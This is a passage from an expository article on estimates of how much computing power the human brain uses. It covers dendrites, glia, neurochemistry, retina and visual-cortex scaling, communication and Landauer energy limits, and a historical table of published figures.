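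The two figures agree, but this is weak support for either, since both rest on assumptions about dendrites that nobody has tested in a working brain. The network's size is also only an upper limit on what is needed to imitate the cell. Beniaguev and his colleagues thought that a smaller network probably exists, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Their network imitated a model of the cell rather than a living cell, and they required a closer match than a brain may need. Carlsmith adds that needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane does not mean that a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev's team proposed a direct test, in which researchers would try to teach a living cortical neuron a task that a network of this kind can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano,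 a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, was very skeptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

Other studies approximated neurons well with far simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. The network explained 94% of the variance in the model's responses, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed pyramidal model with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the total. They used input patterns resembling those in a living brain. They studied a different cell type from Beniaguev's, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that dendrites may behave more simply under natural conditions than under random stimulation.

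Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the computation needed. His example assumes that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10. Without dendrites, adding up the inputs and determining whether the neuron fires takes 1,010 FLOP. Grouping the inputs into ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises this to 1,120 FLOP. Because a dendrite is a branching tree, it cannot have more branching points than inputs, so even the maximum number of nonlinear functions would raise the total only about elevenfold.

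This argument works only for a program that updates every input at every time step. An event-driven program does much less work at synapses, so dendrites account for a larger share of the computation. If 1,000 inputs each carry one spike per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, and adding it takes 1 FLOP. Computing 100 nonlinear functions in the same millisecond takes 1,000 FLOPs. As Carlsmith acknowledges, dendrites could therefore raise an estimate based on spikes by a factor of 100 or 1,000, unless the program can skip inactive branches.

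Most of the disagreement over dendrites is about how many separate parts, or compartments, a model neuron needs. Simulating a human brain takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s with five compartments per neuron, as in the more detailed 2025 model described earlier, and at least 10^21 FLOP/s with 10,000. Several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted expected a few compartments to be enough. He leans toward that view, though he considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computing power firing decisions require.

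### Glia, neuromodulators and chemistry

A process can be essential to the brain and still take little computing power to model. The clearest example is neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. More than 200 are known, and they affect mood, learning and consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would almost certainly have to include them, even the ones still undiscovered. But they expect only minor difficulty in adding each new one once someone has measured its effects.

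Some of these substances also drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse with the source. Simulations suggest that dopamine from one synapse can reach receptors 20 micrometers away, and that nitric oxide, a gas, can travel 100 to 200 micrometers. A model can use a coarse grid for a gas that spreads this widely, but substances that stay close to their source require a finer grid, with spacing about as small as the parts of a neuron.

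Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium travel through networks of them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if it had to model glia in as much detail as neurons. The amount of computation would increase much less, because calcium levels in glia change over seconds and the program could update them far less often than it updates neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom rate the need to model glia only as "possible".

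Simulating the chemistry inside synapses could take far more computing power. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in strengthening and weakening a synapse, and some published models of learning track more than 30 of them. Each molecule can also have many states. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate group or not has 2^10, or 1,024, possible forms, and a model may have to represent them separately if they act differently. Synapses are also so small that some of these molecules occur in very low numbers, which average concentrations describe poorly. A chemical switch that holds its state in a larger volume can flip at random in a volume smaller than a femtoliter (the volume of a cube one micrometer on a side).

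However, the number of molecules in a synapse is a poor guide to how many variables a model needs. Much of the chemistry may be parallel ways of doing a few jobs, such as starting a change in the synapse's strength and then maintaining it. This redundancy would make the synapse more reliable without making its behavior more complicated. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a single weight per synapse is too simple, but that a handful of variables probably covers most of what experimenters have observed. Adding variables also need not slow a simulation much. Carlsmith cites an artificial network that took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run after researchers added 30 variables per synapse.

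His main argument for leaving chemistry out of the total is that much of it is slow. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines disappear and form over two weeks. If a human brain has 10^14 synapses and replaces 4% of them every two weeks, about 3 million change every second. Even at a million FLOP per change, simulating this would add only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the lowest estimate for spikes arriving at synapses. Many chemical signals inside cells spread by diffusion and take seconds or longer, and changes in gene expression take minutes to hours.

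The same reasoning could greatly lower the roadmap's estimate for level 6, which is 10^25 FLOP/s because the model updates all 10^18 concentrations 10,000 times per second. If ten updates per second were enough, the chemistry would take 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than the electrical model at level 5.

Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. Even if a synapse rarely changes strength, the processes that trigger a change may have to track its activity continuously. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, produces lasting changes but depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. Calcium levels in a synapse also rise and fall quickly. A realistic model would therefore need short time steps for some chemicals and long ones for the rest, and nobody knows how many chemicals belong in each group.

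### Quantum proposals

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum effects are important to how the brain works. Hameroff locates these effects in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. If the proposal were right, an ordinary computer might be unable to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the brain has about 10^16 microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit and all worked as a single system, an ordinary computer would need an impossibly large memory to represent their joint state.

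The main objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that they would break down within 10^−13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp argued in 2006 that nothing known about the brain requires an explanation beyond classical computation. Supporters reply that cells may be able to protect quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it very unlikely that an emulation would need quantum computing. They also point out that if the parts of a single cell could compute so much, animals would hardly need large brains, which use a lot of energy.

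### Noise, redundancy and simple models

Random events affect the brain at every scale. Synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter, and channels open by chance, which shifts the timing of spikes. Anders Sandberg argued in a 2013 paper that a brain whose functioning depended on microscopic details would behave erratically. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large brain model, the whole pattern of firing reorganized within half a second. Real brains work reliably despite many such disturbances, so their performance probably does not depend on the exact time of every spike. Carlsmith guesses that average firing rates are enough in many contexts, but some tasks require precise timing. Barn owls, for instance, locate sounds from spikes timed to within a fraction of a millisecond.

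Noise limits how precise a model has to be, but it does not show that a model can leave out a whole mechanism. Better evidence comes from a few small circuits whose function researchers understand. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters generate the rhythms that drive its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of part of this circuit, each with different synapse strengths and neuron properties. Very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm, so a model can get many biological values wrong and still work. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details also help the animal change smoothly between rhythms, which most models cannot reproduce.

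One neuron in locusts helps them jump away from approaching objects. The currents in its dendrites and cell body appear to multiply using logarithms. If so, a simulation could replace those currents with a few arithmetic operations. This kind of simplification requires knowing what a neuron computes, which nobody knows for most neurons in the human brain.

Simple models also predict the spikes of single neurons fairly well. In one review, they predicted 60% to 82% of the spikes that pyramidal cells repeated reliably. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypassed the dendrites and any computation they perform. Published successes may also be unrepresentative because researchers who fail to capture a circuit with a simple model are less likely to report it. Carlsmith suggests a more favorable explanation, that the circuits modeled successfully were simply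 the easiest to measure.

From this evidence, he concludes that a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than enough to capture when neurons fire. His impression is that a substantial fraction of the computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would agree. However, there is no consensus. Erik De Schutter told him that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist mainly out of habit. The evidence makes level 10 look like an unreasonable basis for an estimate, but it does not settle whether to use level 4 or level 5, whose figures in the table differ by a factor of 10,000.

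### Testing which details matter

Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of detail a "strictly empirical question". To answer it, researchers could build a very detailed model of one animal's nervous system and check that it predicts activity and behavior they had not used to construct it. They would then simplify one part at a time, for instance by merging the compartments of each neuron or leaving out the glia, and repeat the checks. If the predictions stayed accurate, the model would not need that detail for those tasks. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a version of this test, with the most detailed model as the "gold standard".

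Without the first check, against the animal, the experiment shows only that a simple model agrees with a complicated one, and both may be wrong. The researchers should also readjust the remaining parameters after each removal, because the crustacean circuit shows that different settings can compensate for one another. Even a successful emulation would not immediately reveal the minimum detail needed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to contain more detail than later ones, since nobody will yet know what is safe to omit.

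Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. They want researchers to measure the wiring, molecular makeup and activity of the same individual animal. The main difficulty is a lack of data rather than computing power, because these nervous systems are small and a single graphics processor can simulate one the size of an insect's.

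The worm's wiring diagram was the first completed for any animal. Even so, Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith around 2020 that no model captured even half of its nervous system's biological behavior. By 2025, models that combined the wiring with a simulated body reproduced specific behaviors. Researchers have also proposed activating the worm's neurons with light and recording how the others respond, to measure what each neuron does with its inputs. Such experiments matter because several models often fit passive recordings equally well.

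Whole-brain mapping and simulation are further along in the fly. Researchers have completed several wiring diagrams of the adult fly, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain models reproduce known circuit dynamics. This is evidence that simpler models can be enough, because most of these diagrams contain little information about molecules. If wiring explains a circuit's response, the missing chemistry cannot be essential to that response, though it may be essential to others. Current models largely leave out neuromodulation, and matching the dynamics of circuits that scientists already understood is a weaker test than correctly predicting those of an unfamiliar circuit.

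In larval zebrafish, researchers can record nearly the whole brain at once by imaging calcium, an indirect sign of neural activity. They have also scanned several whole brains in enough detail to see synapses, but in 2025 they were still correcting the resulting maps. No method yet records single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, and data on both wiring and activity from the same individual are extremely rare. For these reasons, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe validated emulations of all three animals as a goal, and researchers don't yet have a model they could use for the experiment of removing parts one by one.

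Successfully simulating the brains of worms, flies and fish would settle some of the dispute over glia and neuromodulators. It would settle less of the dispute over dendrites, because the evidence for very complex dendrites comes from models of pyramidal cells in the mammalian cortex, which these animals lack. Testing those cells would require at least a validated model of a piece of mouse brain.

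## Estimating without a simulation: function, communication and energy

Analysts can estimate the brain's computing power without modeling neurons in detail or settling which biological details matter. One way is to find a program that does the same job as part of the brain and scale up from the computing power the program needs. Other methods start from the amount of information that travels between neurons, or from the energy the brain uses. Each method depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

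### Scaling up from the retina

Carlsmith calls the first approach the functional method:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the program ÷ share of the brain that does the task

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most of the brain, and programmers had already written similar operations for robot vision. As Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains, about a million nerve fibers leave the retina. He assumed that each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image, about ten times per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so the whole retina comes to

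10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

This is 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. An instruction is close enough to a FLOP for such a rough estimate.

The factor of 100,000 depends on the size of the retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. Webvision's *Facts and Figures Concerning the Human Retina* gives an area of 1,094 square millimeters, more than ten times as much. At Moravec's thickness, the retina's volume would be about 0.55 cubic centimeters. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters is only about 2,700 times as large, which lowers the estimate from 10^14 to less than 3 × 10^12.

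Volume may also be the wrong basis for scaling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He later defended volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg replied that the retina's tissue is built differently from the rest of the brain, and preferred to count neurons. The table shows several options that Carlsmith compared. Its last column starts from newer models of the retina, described below.

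| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Brain estimate from Moravec's 10^9 per second | Brain estimate from neural networks, 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

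Nobody knows which of these quantities, if any, computation is proportional to. The retina also differs from the rest of the brain in ways that no scaling factor can correct for. It probably changes less with experience, it has fewer connections, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction. Still, several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

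The claim that the program does the same task as the retina is also doubtful. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash did not come, and adjust to light levels that vary by a factor of a billion over a day. Moravec's program does none of this. He also acknowledged that 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's neurons is probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure assumes very efficient programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time. In the essay *ripples and puddles*, he adds that representing each neuron separately would take more computation, "maybe a lot."

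Some evidence supports treating neurons in groups. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, which suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If so, a program could perhaps track those ten quantities instead of the individual cells.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, and these networks need far more computation. One, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of responses from salamander cells. Most of this goes into processing the image, so predicting additional cells adds little. If 2,500 cells share the network, each cell requires about 10^7 FLOP/s, and a million cells would require 10^13 FLOP/s. A network for primate cells, by Batty and colleagues, takes about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 FLOP/s for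 the retina's million cells.

These totals depend heavily on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment with the salamander network covers only 5 to 15 cells. At that size, each cell needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s and the retina 2 × 10^15, which is 200 times Carlsmith's figure. On the other hand, the networks may be larger than necessary. With 2,500 cells, the salamander network takes about twice as much computation as a program that classifies ten much larger color images per second. Predicting every spike may also be harder than supplying the brain with useful visual information. For these reasons, Carlsmith treats the estimates of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s as weak evidence.

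### Kurzweil's figures and other tasks

In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the functional method to hearing, using software by Lloyd Watts and colleagues that imitates parts of the human auditory system. By Carlsmith's account, locating sounds took 10^11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil assigned the task to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^14 calculations per second, the same as Moravec's result. Kurzweil also gave a more cautious functional estimate of 10^16. He put simulation compute, the amount needed to simulate the brain in detail, at 10^19, a thousand times more.

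In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with neural networks. The speech recognition system Deep Speech 2 needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech roughly as well as a person. Drexler assumed that this task uses more than 0.1% of the brain, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. If translation uses 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need about 10^13 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts (2015, updated 2019), Drexler concluded from several such comparisons that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s.

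Kurzweil and Drexler both used a share of about 0.1% for a hearing task, so the hundredfold difference between their results comes entirely from the programs. Unless locating a sound takes a hundred times as much computation as understanding speech, at least one program is a poor measure of what its task requires.

The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a large part of the brain for some time, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Scaling up from mental arithmetic would therefore give a figure that is far too low. Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware* that computer chess supported his estimate. Carlsmith doubts that board games are a good guide, because the brain did not evolve to play them. He considers recognizing objects such as food and predators a better test.

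### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's own functional estimate compares the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with image-recognition networks from around 2020. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, sorts images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, at least on a standard test that allows five guesses per image. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

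The comparison has some basis. The early layers of these networks respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), which handles early visual processing. Cadena and colleagues predicted spikes in the V1 of monkeys using a network trained only to classify images. It explained 51.6% of the variation that a model could in principle explain, slightly more than a network they trained directly on the recordings.

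However, classifying images is only a small part of what the visual cortex does. It also responds to an animal's movements, fills in missing parts of a moving image and learns from experience. In the monkey study, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded, and about 28% on average in those neurons. Carlsmith estimates from these figures that the classifier's features account for at least 7% of the variation in V1's spikes, though they may account for a different share of its computation.

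He therefore has to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into work like the network's, and how much more computation the network would need to recognize images as well as people do. The table combines his guesses. He puts V1 at 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and the whole visual cortex at 1% to 10%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that does the network's work | 10% of visual cortex | 1% of visual cortex | 1% of V1 |
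| Share of the brain's neurons | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.03% |
| Extra computation to reach human level | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The low estimate includes extra computation for larger images, because a typical network receives about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has about a million fibers. The factor of 100 comes from BiT-L, a larger network that needs 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. BiT-L does better with unfamiliar images, which such programs handle badly. Earlier networks had scored 40% to 45% lower on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable, than on other tests. Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the final factor of ten in the high estimate.

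Choosing a different task could raise the estimate again. EfficientDet-D7, a program that also finds each object's position in the image, takes 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. But when researchers showed images for only 200 milliseconds, networks identified the objects more accurately than people did, although people generally did better when the images had been altered.

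Carlsmith is most doubtful about the share of the cortex. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It is unclear that any fraction would be right, even a seemingly safe one such as a millionth, so even the wide range in the table may seem more cautious than it is.

### Traffic between neurons

Processing units need data to compute, so an estimate of how much information the brain moves might indicate how much it computes. Communication is also easier to measure than computation, because most long-distance signals in the brain are spikes, while there is no agreed definition of an operation.

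AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test generates a large random network of points joined by links, or edges. Starting from one point, the computer visits its neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on until it has followed every edge it can reach. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. To apply the measure to a brain, AI Impacts treats each synapse as an edge and each arriving spike as one traversal:

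1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

In November 2014 the highest score for a computer was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just inside this range. The networks used in the test have about 32 links per point, compared with several thousand per neuron, and their links are random, whereas many of the brain's are local. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little, because the search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

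The step from TEPS to FLOP/s is much weaker. Carlsmith's summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), reports that AI Impacts compared eight top supercomputers and found about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers designed those machines. Graph 500's creators introduced the test partly because supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. The brain's balance between the two may be completely different, and AI Impacts did not investigate this.

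This method and Carlsmith's mechanistic method both start by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate, so if that rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor. This makes the method less independent of estimates based on computation than AI Impacts suggests when it calls the method relatively independent. The supercomputer ratio amounts to allowing 500 to 600 FLOP per arriving spike, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100.

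Paul Christiano's version compares the brain with a single graphics processor, the V100. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* sets out the argument. If a neuron fires once per second and its timing matters to the millisecond, the spike can come at any of 1,000 moments, so it carries log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. Timing to the microsecond would only double this to 20. From the number and length of the brain's fibers, Christiano estimates the following traffic:

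| | Brain, bytes per second | V100, bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Short distance (nearby neurons, or memory on the chip) | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Long distance (across the brain, or off the chip) | 10^9 | 3 × 10^11 |

The V100 moves about 10 times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. Christiano argues that if two computers are comparable in one respect and nothing else is known about them, the best guess is that they are comparable in other respects too. The brain's computing power would then be similar to or lower than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

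His figure is lower than that of AI Impacts partly because AI Impacts counts each spike at every one of the thousands of synapses it reaches. His short-distance total is about what 86 billion neurons would send if each fired once per second and each spike were counted only once.

Christiano's argument also depends on which computer he compares with the brain. Older processors did less arithmetic per byte moved than graphics processors do, so using one of them would give a much lower figure for the brain. He replies that any efficient system, whether designed or evolved, should divide its resources fairly evenly between computing and communicating, since each is of limited use without the other. But we can infer little about FLOP/s from an even division of energy or space unless the brain's parts compute about as efficiently as a chip's, which is itself in question. Carlsmith has not checked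 either estimate in detail and mentions them mainly to encourage further work.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a computer uses to erase information. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states, but only one after it is reset to 0. The reset lowers the cell's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of its surroundings to rise by at least as much, so the cell has to give off heat. According to Landauer's principle, the minimum heat is k × T × ln 2 per bit erased, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature.

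The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin and its power about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

Energy per bit = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

Bits erased per second = 20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

The figure of 20 watts overstates the energy available for signaling, because by one rough estimate 40% of the brain's energy goes into upkeep. Subtracting that share would lower the limit by less than half.

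The limit in FLOP/s depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, the limit is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases about 8 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current multiplier circuits also discard many intermediate results. Carlsmith's figure for these circuits is 10^19 FLOP/s, which implies that each FLOP erases about 700 bits.

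These limits are for an ideal computer that does ordinary arithmetic on 20 watts. Applying them to the brain assumes that the brain erases at least as many bits as that computer would when doing the same work, which Landauer's principle doesn't guarantee. For example, finding the factors of a product of two prime numbers need not erase any information, because the product and its factors determine each other, but a computer may still need a great many FLOP to do it.

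In principle, a machine whose steps were reversible could carry out almost any computation with very few erasures. Christiano gives a hypothetical example in which proteins multiply large tables of numbers directly. Landauer's principle would require those multiplications to be reversible, but reversible multiplications are just as useful for neural networks. He therefore agrees that the principle alone sets no upper limit on the brain's computation.

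He still expects a limit, for engineering reasons. An ordinary computer can use energy to force its parts into a known state before the next step, but a reversible one cannot, so its designer has to account for every physical variable that might affect the result. Christiano thinks a brain able to do this would be far more impressive than any other known biological machinery. Most of the experts Carlsmith cites on this question were confident that the brain erases many more bits than the number of FLOP needed to match it. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, was not confident of this and thought it possible that some of the brain's processes are nearly reversible and contribute to its computation.

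Christiano also makes a version of the argument that counts ATP molecules instead of bits. Open Philanthropy records Carlsmith's estimate that the brain uses at most about 10^20 molecules of ATP per second. Christiano would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one molecule than engineers get from one FLOP, so he is very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s is enough. He would also bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of a FLOP, which would reduce the figure to 10^19 FLOP/s.

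If these arguments are right, the estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from complex dendrites is too high as a measure of what the brain accomplishes. Simulating the dendrites could still take that much, because a simulation has to calculate effects that happen physically in the brain, and so can need far more operations than the brain performs. For the same reason, the estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for a chemical model of the brain does not conflict with Landauer's principle.

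### How Carlsmith weighs the four methods

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method and its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The visual cortex provides weak evidence that this range is not much too low, since an estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that matching what 1% of V1 does would take about 1,000 times as much computation as the image network uses. The retina networks give higher estimates, but he gives them even less weight. He thinks the brain's abilities are unlikely to require more computation than the energy limits allow, partly because the other methods generally give lower figures and partly because he defers to the experts.

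He finds the reasons to expect a figure below his mechanistic range more convincing than the reasons to expect one above it. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells and could never redesign it from scratch, so engineers may find more efficient ways to do the same work. Counting the activity of low-level parts can also overstate what a system computes. For example, a V100 chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at 10^9 clock ticks per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do.

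Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his own judgments of the evidence and were not calculated from a statistical model.

These figures refer to the computing power sufficient for any cognitive task the brain can perform, assuming adequate memory and communication and the right software. They don't measure how likely anyone is to write or train that software, which he warns may be extremely difficult. His median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for running one particular type of brain model is a separate figure.

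## How the published estimates changed, and the forecasts built on them

Some of the earliest figures for the brain described its memory rather than its speed. In 1950 Alan Turing, in the paper that proposed his test for machine intelligence, wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he favored the lower values. In 1958 John von Neumann estimated 10^20 bits, assuming that the brain stores every nerve impulse of a lifetime. Later estimates differed even more. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer inferred from memory experiments that people learn about 2 bits per second while awake, or some 1.5 × 10^9 bits in total. In 2003 Wang, Liu and colleagues treated memories as relations between neurons and arrived at 10^8432 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom, who list the last three figures in a survey of earlier estimates, point out that 10^8432 bits is far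 more than physics allows any material system to hold.

### The estimates in date order

Moravec began estimating the brain's speed in the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, which gave about 10^12 operations per second. Other researchers thought this horribly pessimistic, because the computers in AI laboratories ran at only 10^6. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing machines were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec later scaled up from an estimate for the retina instead, which raised his figure for the brain to 10^13 in a 1988 book and to 10^14 in 1997.

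Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing power in two ways in 1989. The first method used the energy needed to send impulses past the gaps in an axon's insulation, and gave 2 × 10^15 operations per second, with a range of 10^13 to 10^16. The second scaled up from the retina and gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the higher of Kurzweil's two main estimates in 2005 multiplied 10^16 synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations per event to get 10^19 calculations per second.

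The latest figure in the table comes from Sharma's 2026 preprint, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, which uses the brain as a unit of computing power. The values for von Neumann and Merkle, and for Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, come from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey.

| Author | Year | Value | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | 10^10 to 10^15 | bits stored | Cites existing estimates |
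| von Neumann | 1958 | 10^20 | bits stored | Every impulse in a lifetime |
| Moravec | 1974 | 10^12 | operations/s | Switching operations |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 | operations/s | Retina, scaled by neurons |
| Merkle | 1989 | 10^13 to 10^16 | operations/s | Energy per impulse |
| Merkle | 1989 | 10^12 to 10^14 | operations/s | Retina |
| Moravec | 1997 | 10^14 | instructions/s | Retina, scaled by volume |
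| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | calculations/s | Connections × rate |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^16 | calculations/s | Functional estimate |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^19 | calculations/s | Detailed simulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 | FLOP/s | Simulation at levels 4 to 6 |
| AI Impacts | 2015, updated 2019 | 10^12 to 10^28 | FLOP/s | Collection of others' estimates |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | FLOP/s | Mechanistic method |
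| Zanichelli and colleagues | 2025 | 10^19 | FLOP/s | Simulation, every synapse at every step |
| Sharma | 2026 | 10^15 to 10^17 | FLOP/s | Taken from earlier literature |

The widest range in the table is the least reliable. AI Impacts copied many of its entries from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey without reviewing them, and warned that some did not look credible. The upper end, 10^28, is Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate, which counts state changes in the building blocks of microtubules as computation.

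At least two entries in the survey don't follow from their inputs. One, credited to Seitz, gives 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second. That is the product of 50 billion neurons and 40 firings per second, and it leaves out the entry's assumed 20,000 synapses per neuron. Including them would raise the result at least ten-thousandfold. Another entry gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits of memory for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, although its inputs multiply to 1.12 × 10^17. It's worth redoing the multiplication before quoting a value from a collection like this.

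### Convergence or custom

The uncertainty in functional estimates has not shrunk since the late 1980s, although several of them fall between 10^13 and 10^16. Merkle's 1989 range, based on energy use, spanned a factor of 1,000, and Carlsmith's plausible range in 2020 spanned a factor of 10,000. Simulation estimates vary more than functional ones, mainly because the simulations differ in their level of detail and in how they update synapses.

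Many estimates with similar results also use similar inputs. Alan Dix's 2005 estimate, 10^16 synaptic operations per second, is close to Kurzweil's from 1999. Dix assumed a tenth as many neurons as Kurzweil but ten times as many synapses on each, so both had 10^14 synapses. Dix multiplied this by a rate of 100 per second, and Kurzweil by 200. At Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 per second, the same synapses would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second. Carlsmith's range still includes 10^16, but only because he allows up to 100 FLOP per spike and up to ten times as many synapses, which offsets the lower firing rates.

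Sharma's preprint shows how such a number becomes a convention. Sharma uses 10^16 FLOP/s as a central value, calling it "an interpretable reference unit", and does not claim that this much computing power would reproduce a mind. Sharma cites Sandberg and Bostrom among the sources for the range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but the levels of detail that participants at their workshop favored require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

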